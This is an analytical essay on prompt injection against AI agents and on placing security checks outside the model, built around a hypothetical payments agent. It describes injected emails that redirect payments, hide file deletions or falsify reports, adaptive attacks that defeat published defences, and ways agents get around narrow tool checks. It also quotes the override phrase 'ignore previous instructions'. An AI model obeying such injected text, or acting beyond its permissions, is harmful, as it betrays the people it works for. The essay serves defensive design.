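# Where the Security Boundary of an AI Agent Should Lie: Prompt Injection and Execution-Level Control

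## How text becomes action in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model produces text, and when that text contains a request for an action, such as sending an email or running a command, the software performs the action and returns the result to the model. People now use agents to write code, answer mail, trade shares and make payments. To do this work, an agent has to read material its owner did not write, including web pages, documents and messages from strangers. Some of that material may come from an attacker, and the model can mistake a sentence in it for an instruction. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

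Hostile text can make a chatbot give a bad answer, and it can also make an agent delete files or move money. Defenders can try to make the model ignore such text. Because an agent acts through the software around the model, they can also control what that software will carry out when the model does not ignore it. The central question in agent security is how much protection each approach can guarantee.

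### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A turn starts when the user types a request. The software around the model then assembles a prompt, which is a list containing general instructions, definitions of the tools that the model may call, a note on the folder in which the agent is working, and finally the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The whole list becomes one sequence of tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model continues the sequence with tokens of its own.

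The continuation may be a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model emits a call to a tool named "shell" with the command "cat README.md", which prints the file. The model only writes this request as text. Codex runs the command on the user's computer, appends the output (here, the file's contents) to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer prompt. A single turn can contain hundreds of these rounds.

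The file's contents are now in the same sequence as the user's request. They are labeled as tool output, but whoever wrote the README has contributed to the input the model uses to work out its next step. Codex resends the earlier conversation with every new message, so the contents stay in the prompt until the conversation grows too long and the software condenses it.

Codex's permissions appear both as text in the prompt and as limits enforced by separate software. One item in the prompt describes the sandbox, a confined environment for shell commands. The model may not follow that description, but the sandbox software confines the commands when they run, whatever the model has written. In January 2026 the sandbox covered only the shell tool that comes with Codex, so external tools that users connected had to enforce their own limits.

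Other agents differ in their details, but the US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines an agent by this cycle, as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function) and puts the result into the next prompt.

### Direct and indirect injection

NIST also locates prompt injection at the point where texts are joined into one prompt. The attack exploits the fact that untrusted input ends up in the same string as a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and includes the hostile text in their own message. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent but controls something it will read, and the user is often the victim.

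Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, researchers had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person prompting it. They showed attacks on Bing's chat assistant (which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4), code-completion tools, and applications they had built themselves. Text hidden from human visitors on a web page could affect the model when a user opened the Bing sidebar next to that page. An email could deliver the text to an assistant that processes mail. A short injection could make the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else. An attacker could also trick users into pasting the text into the chat themselves. Neither "direct" nor "indirect" describes this last case well, since the text comes through the user's message but a third party wrote it.

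Except for copied text, these routes work even when the user does nothing careless. University of Texas teaching slides titled *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise new mail. One message looks like a missed-delivery notice, but its code also contains a hidden instruction to delete as many files as possible and never mention it. The user's mail program displays only the notice. The model also receives the hidden text, as the same kind of tokens as the user's request, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

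Deleted files are one kind of result. Greshake and colleagues also listed stolen data and injections that spread like a worm, as when an email assistant reads a hostile message and sends copies to other people. Other harms on their list need no unusual action. An injected model can give a false summary of a document, hide a source from the user, or insert an undisclosed advertisement. NIST classes both false summaries and the hijacking of agents as attacks on integrity, but they pose very different problems for the design of defences, because the harm of a false summary lies entirely in what the model writes. Text-domain injection is a convenient name for attacks of this kind, which need no forbidden action.

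### The accounts assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier bills. The company is the deployer, the party that supplies the agent's tools, credentials and permissions. The agent reads emails from suppliers and can call a payment tool with two inputs, an account and an amount. The company instructs it to pay only suppliers on an approved list, to pay no more than 1,000 dollars at a time, and to report to a manager which bills it has paid and which are still open. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers ten open-source agent applications, includes a similar real application, a banking assistant that answers questions about accounts and makes payments.

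Three attacks on the assistant will recur.

- Attack A: an email contains text that makes the assistant pay 900 dollars into an account that is not on the approved list.
- Attack B: a supplier on the list sends an invoice for 800 dollars for work it never did, with text that makes the assistant treat the bill as approved.
- Attack C: a supplier in dispute with the company sends an email with text that makes the assistant tell the manager that the dispute is settled.

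All three attacks begin the same way. The email reaches the mailbox, the software appends it to the prompt, and the added text changes the model's next output. In Attack A, that output is a tool call that breaks one of the company's rules. In Attack B, it is a tool call that looks exactly like a proper one, with a listed account and an amount under the limit. Attack C changes a sentence in a report that the assistant was going to send anyway. It moves no money, and the damage comes when the manager believes the altered sentence.

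### What it takes to promise that an attacker stops

Security engineers distinguish between a measure that makes attacks harder and a boundary that they commit to defending. Microsoft draws this distinction in its criteria for fixing flaws in Windows, last revised in May 2026. It defines a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, such as an ordinary program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. If someone finds a way across a boundary and the flaw is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a fix. It makes the same commitment for certain security features, such as BitLocker disk encryption, but not for those it classes as defence in depth, which add protection but cannot fully stop a threat. User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change, is in that class, so Microsoft does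 not by default fix ways around it.

A security boundary is a line that a system's makers promise an attacker cannot cross, and any crossing counts as a vulnerability. A trust boundary is a looser idea. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries, anyway?* quotes the security researcher Crispin Cowan, who describes a security boundary as a trust boundary that code and data can pass only when a security policy authorises it. Each supplier email that enters the accounts assistant's prompt crosses a trust boundary. Whether it meets a security boundary at any point depends on what the company has built.

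*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the classic design for enforcing such a line. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a user authorized to log in and run programs might be malicious. The report proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to access another program, data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

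The report put three requirements on the mechanism that does the comparing. Nobody must be able to tamper with it. It must run every time. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the other two. These are demanding conditions, as the report showed with a commercial Honeywell machine. Its hardware confined each user's program to that program's own area of memory, but the confinement lapsed whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check did not always run. One might reply that the operating system was then the checker. In that case the checker had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. (By the same standard, the Codex sandbox is a control on one tool. It is no reference monitor for the whole agent, because tools from outside do not go through it.)

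Anderson was also sceptical of testing security by attack. A team of hired attackers can reveal a flaw by breaking in, but its failure to break in shows very little about whether the system is secure. A low rate of successful attacks is therefore welcome, but it does not establish a security boundary.

The trusted computing base includes every part that has to work for the promise to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means that the system relies on the part, whether or not the part is trustworthy. Anything outside the base can fail, or even act maliciously, without breaking the promise. If a sentence in the accounts assistant's instructions is the only thing preventing a payment to a stranger, the language model is in the trusted computing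 base for that rule.

A monitor can meet all three of Anderson's requirements and still approve a harmful request, if the program making the request has real authority and uses it for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a nearly true example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

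The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, since users had good reasons to supply them. It could not carry a list of sensitive files, because the list would need changing whenever somebody added one. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it to write in its home directory. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler could write the debugging output only to that file.

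The accounts assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the company's authority to pay, and it takes in text from suppliers who have no such authority. Every call it makes to the payment tool carries its valid credentials, regardless of whose instructions prompted the call. The assistant is arguably more vulnerable than the compiler, because a supplier's email can influence which action it takes, while the compiler's user could choose only a file name.

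### Two simple answers

A system might be able to guarantee that it stops the attacker at any of four points on the path from email to harm: when the email enters the prompt, when the model produces its output, just before the software runs a tool call, or when the manager reads the report. Zhou and colleagues observe that an injection's success depends both on how the agent interprets the content and on the controls that its environment enforces. Each of the two simple answers to where the security boundary should lie focuses on one of these factors.

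One answer is to make the model resist injected instructions. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes this as the usual practice in companies that run agents. Their teams clean up incoming text, add instructions to ignore conflicting commands, and run classifiers that flag suspicious content. Model providers, the companies that train the models, add further training, some of which teaches a model to trust some sources more than others. If all this works, the accounts assistant reads the email in Attack A, ignores the instruction in it, and goes on to the next bill. This answer is attractive because a model that never followed an attacker's text would avoid both the payment in Attack A and the false report in Attack C.

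The other answer is to accept that some prompt injections will succeed, and to restrict what the model can do when they do. NIST notes that designers may assume injection is possible and, for example, use several models with different permissions. The O'Reilly essay argues for a check on every consequential action. In its example, a purchasing agent may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to 50,000 dollars, and it needs a human's consent above 10,000. When the agent proposes to approve an invoice for 1.2 million dollars, a few lines of ordinary code compare the amount with the limit, reject the action and notify a human, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

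Software that does this job is called an execution-control layer. It runs outside the model and follows a set of rules, its policy, to allow, refuse or confine each action before the action takes effect. Some writers call it a kernel, the word Anderson's report used for the software part of a reference monitor, but it is separate from an operating system's kernel. For the accounts assistant, the layer would compare the account in each payment call with the approved list and the amount with 1,000 dollars. Attack A then fails at the payment tool, however persuasive the email was. For that rule, the trusted computing base no longer includes the model, but it does include the code that makes the comparison, the approved list and everyone who can edit the list.

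## Defences inside the model and how far they hold

Model providers have recently come much closer to a model that ignores injected text, which would stop Attack C as well as Attack A. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, fell by a factor of about eighteen, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

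Models of the same generation can differ a good deal in how well they resist prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that attackers succeeded 2.87% of the time against GPT-6 Sol, Astra's sister model, which is nearly fourteen times the rate against Astra. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* states that protection in the model will never be 100% effective. A comparison with databases, where engineers did solve a similar problem, helps explain why.

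### Why a prompt cannot work like a database query

Suppose the company also has a web page where staff look up suppliers by name. The page's code puts whatever they type between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, a database language. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a quotation mark followed by a command, and the database treats the mark as the end of the name and runs the rest.

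A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer gives the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the typed text goes into the blank, so the text cannot change that structure. If someone types a command into the page, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places SQL injection in the same family of flaws as cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a stranger has posted on it. These flaws arise when one channel carries both commands and data. Engineers brought them under control by changing how systems handle input, after better detection of hostile input had not been enough.

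This cure is hard to apply to prompts because English has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The same words, "Please pay the attached invoice", are an instruction when the manager writes them and data when they appear in a supplier's email. A prompt does contain role labels, but no separate program reads them first and fixes the structure, as happens with a parameterised query. The labels are tokens that enter the same calculation as the email, and they affect the model's output only as strongly as training has made them. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

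In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, warns that comparing the two is dangerous. The article gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. An engineer who sees this as SQL injection will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, and may believe a vendor who claims to have one. David C doubts that an equivalent will ever exist, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

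David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the Tymshare compiler by tying its authority to a particular file. Authority can't be tied to anything comparable inside a language model, because the manager's words and the supplier's words jointly determine every token of the output. The NCSC therefore advises reducing the likelihood and impact of injection and treating the remaining risk as permanent. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a bad use for a language model.

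This argument is strong against any promise of immunity but much weaker as a forecast of how often attacks will succeed, and David C words the forecast cautiously. Learned judgement can make mistakes rare without ruling them out. Human clerks, for example, have no grammar for separating instructions from data either, yet they read letters from strangers and mostly take orders only from their employer, though some fall for fraud. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* draws a similar parallel and classes injection as social engineering, like a phishing email.

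Perfect separation would also prevent agents from doing some legitimate tasks, because those tasks require outside text to influence what the agent does. A user may ask a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a README, which are instructions written by a third party. The accounts assistant has to take the amount it pays from an invoice.

### How the main defences work

Providers strengthen the role labels by training the model on an instruction hierarchy, in which tool results rank below the user's message. In some training conversations, a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one. For instance, a system message might limit payments to listed suppliers while an email contains a request to pay someone else. Training rewards answers that follow the system message. The conversations must also include harmless requests from lower-ranked sources, or the model will learn to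 refuse ordinary work.

This training works best when two labelled instructions clearly conflict, which may be why models do much better against direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones. An agent needs its tool results, so it cannot learn to ignore them. Hostile text may also contain no instruction. The email in Attack B could state that the manager approved the bill last Tuesday, which contradicts nothing in the system message. The ranking also fails when a user pastes in a stranger's text, because the model then gives that text the user's authority, as Anthropic found in an internal exercise.

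Deployers can mark untrusted text without retraining the model. Their software puts an email between tags, or replaces the spaces between its words with an unusual character, and they state in the system message that text in this form is only data. Researchers call the more elaborate versions spotlighting. A related trick, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. StruQ, a research system, combines marking with training that teaches the model to follow instructions in one delimited part of the prompt and ignore any in the other. All of these methods make the source of the text more conspicuous, but the model still processes the text.

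Even plain warnings in the prompt can help. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with hostile instructions in places like file names, file contents and terminal output. On average the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. On a subset with high attack success, defensive instructions in the prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their tasks. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.28), so general ability was a poor guide to resistance.

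In adversarial training, the provider attacks the model while it is still learning. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an automated agent that searches for successful injections. Training rewards the model for completing the user's task despite these injections, and the attacker then has to find new ones. Legitimate tasks have to count towards the reward, because the model could otherwise learn to avoid injections by ignoring every email, which would make it useless.

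OpenAI attributes Astra's resistance to injection to scaling up this method. But its internal test also draws its attacks from GPT-Red, so the 0.21% measures resistance to the kind of attacker Astra trained against, and an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. OpenAI has also had the security company Gray Swan run outside tests. It has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass almost every case in them.

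Classifiers are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of Anthropic's agent products, a small, fast model can inspect each tool result before the main model receives it. Anthropic accepts the delay because reviewing the logs later would reveal little. If an injected agent has sent data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. On the output side, Claude Code's auto mode decides which actions may run without the user's approval. It catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions before they run. This figure covers the model's own overreach, not attacks.

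Attackers can reword an attack so that a classifier doesn't recognise it. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which can be rephrased in endless ways. More sophisticated filters can fail when the attack appears in an unfamiliar place. Nguyen and colleagues tried classifiers built for chat safety on their high-risk subset, and about 44% of attacks still succeeded. A classifier that is itself a language model can also be targeted by an injection in the text it inspects.

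### Attackers who know the defence

Many of these defences looked excellent when they were published, but the published tests usually used a static benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks written before the defence existed. Real attackers can study a defence first, then design or adjust an attack using what they learn. This is called an adaptive attack.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate was above 95% for spotlighting and sandwiching, and 96% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. It was above 90% for the classifiers PromptGuard and Model Armor. Human attackers had a 100% success rate.

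Some adaptive attacks are purely mechanical. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) places a string of arbitrary tokens beside the injected instruction, uses the model's internal weights to estimate which substitutions would make the model more likely to comply, tries them, keeps the best, and repeats. Jia and colleagues adapted GCG to StruQ and to SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers to the legitimate instruction. Narisetty and colleagues report that on one benchmark the adapted attack beat StruQ almost every time and SecAlign 88% of the time. On another benchmark, it beat SecAlign 46% of the time.

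Other attacks need hardly any effort. A detector called Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. But it missed 69% of attacks on a different benchmark, and it missed every attack when attackers only added separator tokens.

These results bear out Anderson's warning that a failed break-in is weak evidence of security. They do not show how often current models fail. GCG in this form requires the weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret for their leading models, and the twelve defences predate the training used for GPT-6 Astra. The human attackers' success is harder to dismiss, because people can write and revise injections against any model they can access.

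### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1−(1−p)^k, which rises quickly with k even when p is small.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, show how far this formula holds. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the test used Shade, an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, to attempt indirect injection in coding environments. The table compares the measured rates with two calculations.

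| Attempts | Measured success rate | If every attempt has a 4.7% chance | If 37% of cases are immune and attempts on the rest have a 7.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed within a hundred attempts in almost every case, where a case is a particular task combined with a particular attacker goal. In the test, they failed in more than a third of cases. The most natural explanation is that some cases are more vulnerable than others, so attackers succeed early in those and the later attempts go to cases that resist. If attempts are independent, such variation always lowers the share of cases in which attackers succeed within a fixed number of attempts greater than one, for any given average success rate.

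The last column shows that a little variation between cases is enough to match the data. If 37% of cases are immune and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of succeeding, a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time on average (0.63 × 7.5%). Ten attempts break 54% of the vulnerable cases, or 34% of all cases, and a hundred break nearly all the vulnerable ones.

The close fit does not prove that any case is immune. After a hundred attempts, a case where attacks succeed once in ten thousand tries would look much the same as an immune one. Adaptive attempts are also not independent, since an attacker may learn from failure or keep repeating variants of an idea that cannot work. The pattern still means that a deployer whose task is among the vulnerable cases has much less protection than the average suggests, and will probably not know it.

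Anthropic reports much lower rates for the later Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% after one attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. The formula predicts 9.5% after a hundred, so the measured rate is again lower, although 0.1% is too rounded to support much analysis. The test was Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which covers 19 scenarios according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

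The 63% and 5–6% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that Anthropic made its models ten times safer between the two versions. Some unknown part of the gap may come from differences in the attacks and tasks.

Such effects can be large even for a single model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If attempts were independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth, so the cases in this test must have varied widely as well. A deployer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that clicks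 through web pages.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. Digital Applied (2026) cites one from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8.

Newer models do not always improve on older ones, though. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests, but also reported that it had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. An outside analysis, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards are less effective at blocking injection. These accounts could both be right if they compare Mythos 5 with different predecessors.

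Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts users write to try to get forbidden help, has also slipped. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after observing such a regression. Jailbreaks differ from injection, but defences against them also depend on training.

### What a low success rate is worth

Sceptics conclude from the same evidence that these systems remain open to attack. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was right in the strict sense of "secure", and the later figures do not change that. A provider cannot promise a security boundary when it expects some injections to succeed and cannot list which ones. Model-level defences belong in the category Microsoft calls defence in depth.

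Narisetty and colleagues argue that no amount of training or filtering inside the model can guarantee a refusal. They don't claim that such defences always fail, and they accept them as one layer among several. This position fits the evidence better than either optimism about these defences or dismissal of them.

How much that layer helps depends on how often attackers can try. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that OpenAI's average rates applied to every hostile email the accounts assistant receives, and that each email succeeded or failed independently. The chance that at least one of a hundred such emails would succeed is 98% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% with GPT-6 Astra. That is a large gain for a company that receives a few attacks a year, but with a thousand attacks the chance with Astra would rise to 88%.

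An attacker who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies would succeed at about 21 of them with Astra, down from 377 with Sol. The attacker may not care which companies these are, and the campaign costs almost nothing to run, so it may still be profitable.

A low success rate makes attacks easier to catch. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an injection before it works, and that their failed tool calls can reveal them. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts leaves far more traces than one who needs ten, but defenders must keep and read the logs to find them. A low success rate helps least when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same agent and send only the version that works.

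The harm a successful attack would do matters as much as how often attacks succeed. If one attack in five hundred succeeds, that may be tolerable when the result is a misleading summary from an assistant that sorts newsletters, but it may not be when the result is a wrong payment. For payments, the company can add a rule outside the model, so that the payment no longer depends on the model resisting the attack.

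## Checking actions before they run

In Attack A, the accounts assistant has already written a tool call that would send 900 dollars to an unlisted account. No money moves until software carries out the call, and an execution-control layer can intercept it first.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking tool calls before they run. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, so checking them covers everything it does there. Ordinary code can also check a tool call because it has a fixed structure, unlike the model's reasoning, which is free text.

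### Attack A reaches the payment tool

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to databases, files and other services. The protocol has no built-in step that checks a call before the tool runs it. Microsoft built its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit to add one. In an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, Microsoft measured a policy violation rate of 26.67% for agents restrained only by safety instructions in the prompt.

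The toolkit intercepts the payment call and checks which agent sent it. Each agent has a cryptographic identity, so another program cannot pass as the accounts assistant just by using its name. This check does not stop Attack A because the call does come from the assistant, which is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

Tying the call to a task also helps. *Agent libOS*, a research system by Zhang (2026) that manages agents roughly as an operating system manages programs, can give each running agent a manifest that limits what its current task may do. For example, the manifest could rule out payments while the assistant is compiling the weekly report, even though the company lets it pay bills at other times.

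The next step is to compare the action with policy. The Agent Control Specification, a newer module of Microsoft's toolkit, defines eight points in an agent's run where a policy can apply and what information the policy receives. One of these points is just before a tool call, when the software that runs the agent gives the policy the tool's name, its inputs and a snapshot of the wider context, such as earlier calls and approvals. In an example from Microsoft, the policy checks the recipient's address before an agent sends an email and denies the call if the address is outside the company. In Attack A, the policy denies the payment because the account is not on the list.

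Such a policy can only consider what is in the snapshot. If the software leaves out yesterday's payments, no rule about them can work.

A policy under the specification can also allow the call, allow it with a warning, or escalate it to a human. Suppose the company escalates payments to new accounts, and a busy manager approves the one in Attack A. In Agent libOS, the agent would also have to hold a capability for the operation, the task manifest would have to permit it, and the budget would have to cover it. The manager's mistake therefore cannot create a permission that the assistant never had. But if the assistant already has a capability to pay any account, the manager's approval may be enough to send the money.

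The layer must then ensure that the payment it carries out is the one it approved. Agent libOS checks again immediately before the operation starts, since permissions may have changed while the request was waiting. It also records each operation before starting it. If the computer crashes after sending a payment but before receiving confirmation, the record shows an operation with an unknown outcome, and the system does not automatically send the money again. Microsoft's toolkit logs every attempted call, decision and outcome in a chain where each entry depends on the one before, so later tampering can be detected. Log entries in Agent libOS do not grant permission, so an attacker cannot authorize an action by having the assistant cite last week's approval.

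Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks and found no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in 119 checks of each kind. The checks were written for the system, so they mainly show that it does what its design specifies. Even if they had been a random sample of real use, zero failures in 119 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.5%.

### After a refusal

Refusing a call does not usually end the agent's run. The model receives an error message and may move on to the next bill or try the same payment in a different form. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, point out that every new attempt requires another call to the model. Injected text can therefore waste time and money even if the layer stops every harmful action.

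Gu and Zhu prove that a layer that refuses actions only when safety requires it can be more disruptive than a stricter one, causing arbitrarily more retries. Their example is an agent that releases software after running tests, running a security scan and obtaining approval. The tests and the scan are safe in either order. But if injected text tends to make the agent request an early release once the tests are finished, and the scan is still outstanding, the layer has to refuse, perhaps repeatedly. For their illustrative agent, requiring the scan first reduces disruption when the chance of an early request exceeds 43/60, or about 72%. A wrong estimate of this chance doesn't make the system unsafe, because the stricter order only removes options.

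### Where the check sits

Whether a layer meets Anderson's first two requirements, that it resist tampering and always run, depends largely on where its code runs.

| Place of the check | What it can observe | What could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A library inside the agent's program | Tool calls and whatever context the program supplies | Other code in the same program that skips or changes the check |
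| A gateway between the agent and its tools | The name and inputs of each call sent through it | A direct route to the tool, or hidden behaviour inside the tool |
| A separate process that holds the credentials | Each request for an operation, and its result | A second copy of the credentials, or a flaw in the process |
| An operating-system sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | Harm done through a connection that the sandbox permits |

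Some agents have narrower checks than any of these. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found access checks inside individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell, which the file tool's check did not cover. Rules written in the prompt do worse, since Li and colleagues judge that they meet none of Anderson's requirements.

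A library inside the agent's program can cover every tool that the program calls, and developers can add one without rebuilding their systems. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentKernel* that the library shares its memory with the agent. Any code that gains control of the agent's process could rewrite the policy or call a tool directly. They criticize Microsoft's toolkit on these grounds, describing its core policy engine as such a library. Microsoft describes the toolkit as sitting between the agent and the tool servers. Both descriptions can be right, since a call may have to pass through the policy engine even though the engine runs in the agent's process.

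How serious this is depends on what the agent can do. The email in Attack A can change what the model writes, but text from the model cannot by itself alter the program's memory. If the accounts assistant can only read mail and request payments, an attacker would need a separate software flaw to reach the policy engine. An agent that runs code it has written or downloaded is more vulnerable, particularly if that code runs in the same process as the check.

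Moving the check to a gateway or a separate process removes the shared memory, but the assistant may still be able to bypass the check. If it can read a file that contains the bank password, it can use a general-purpose tool to contact the bank without going through the gateway. Zou and colleagues explicitly assume that no such route exists, and leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure this. For the accounts assistant, the simplest way is to keep the bank credentials only in the process that checks payments. Zhang similarly argues that a check in a wrapper around a tool is not enough, and that it belongs at the operation that touches the resource.

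A gateway also cannot observe what a tool does after the gateway accepts a call. Suppose the company has installed a payment tool from an outside developer, and the tool secretly copies the supplier list to another server. The gateway allows the call because it names a listed account and a permitted amount. An operating-system sandbox can block the extra connection, because the tool must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open it. But the sandbox would not stop Attack A, because a payment to a supplier and a payment to a thief both appear as a permitted connection to the bank.

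AgentKernel's design combines the two kinds of check. It first works out from the tool call which files and network addresses the tool needs. Before the tool starts, a privileged program loads this list into the Linux kernel through eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. The restrictions also apply to any programs the tool launches, and the system pauses any program that violates them. AgentKernel allows an action only if the developer, the company and the rules for the current context all permit it. If the developer permits payments and refunds but the company permits only payments, the agent cannot make refunds.

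This design is a good answer to the problem of a dishonest tool, but Zou and colleagues have not yet measured its speed and security under realistic conditions. Its trusted computing base is also large, and includes language models that classify incoming text and judge ambiguous actions. This makes it hard to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Agent libOS has a similar problem, since its trusted computing base includes the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system. A short program that only compares payments with a list comes much closer to meeting the requirement.

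### Which rules a check can enforce

Even a check that nobody can bypass cannot enforce every rule. Computer scientists worked out which rules are unenforceable well before language models existed. The central result comes from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

A trace is the sequence of steps in one run of a system. For the accounts assistant, one trace might be "read an email, pay a supplier 800 dollars, send the report". Traces can be infinite, because some programs never stop. In the simplest case, a policy is the set of traces that the company finds acceptable.

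A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at some definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. More exactly, every trace outside the policy must have a bad prefix, a finite opening part that no continuation can make acceptable. If P is the policy and t[..i] is the first i steps of a trace t, the condition is:

If t ∉ P, then there is some i such that t[..i] followed by u is outside P for every continuation u.

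Schneider considered monitors that watch a system step by step and halt it if it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so its rule must accept or reject each run on its own. The monitor also can't foresee later steps, so it must halt a run that is unacceptable so far, even if later steps would have corrected it, because the system might stop before taking them. Finally, it can only reject a run after finitely many steps. These three restrictions together define a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt runs enforces only safety properties.

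The company's rule that the assistant pays only listed accounts, and never more than 1,000 dollars at a time, is a safety property. In Attack A, the bad prefix ends with the 900-dollar payment. The layer has access to the steps so far and the assistant's proposed next step, so it can block the payment that would complete the bad prefix.

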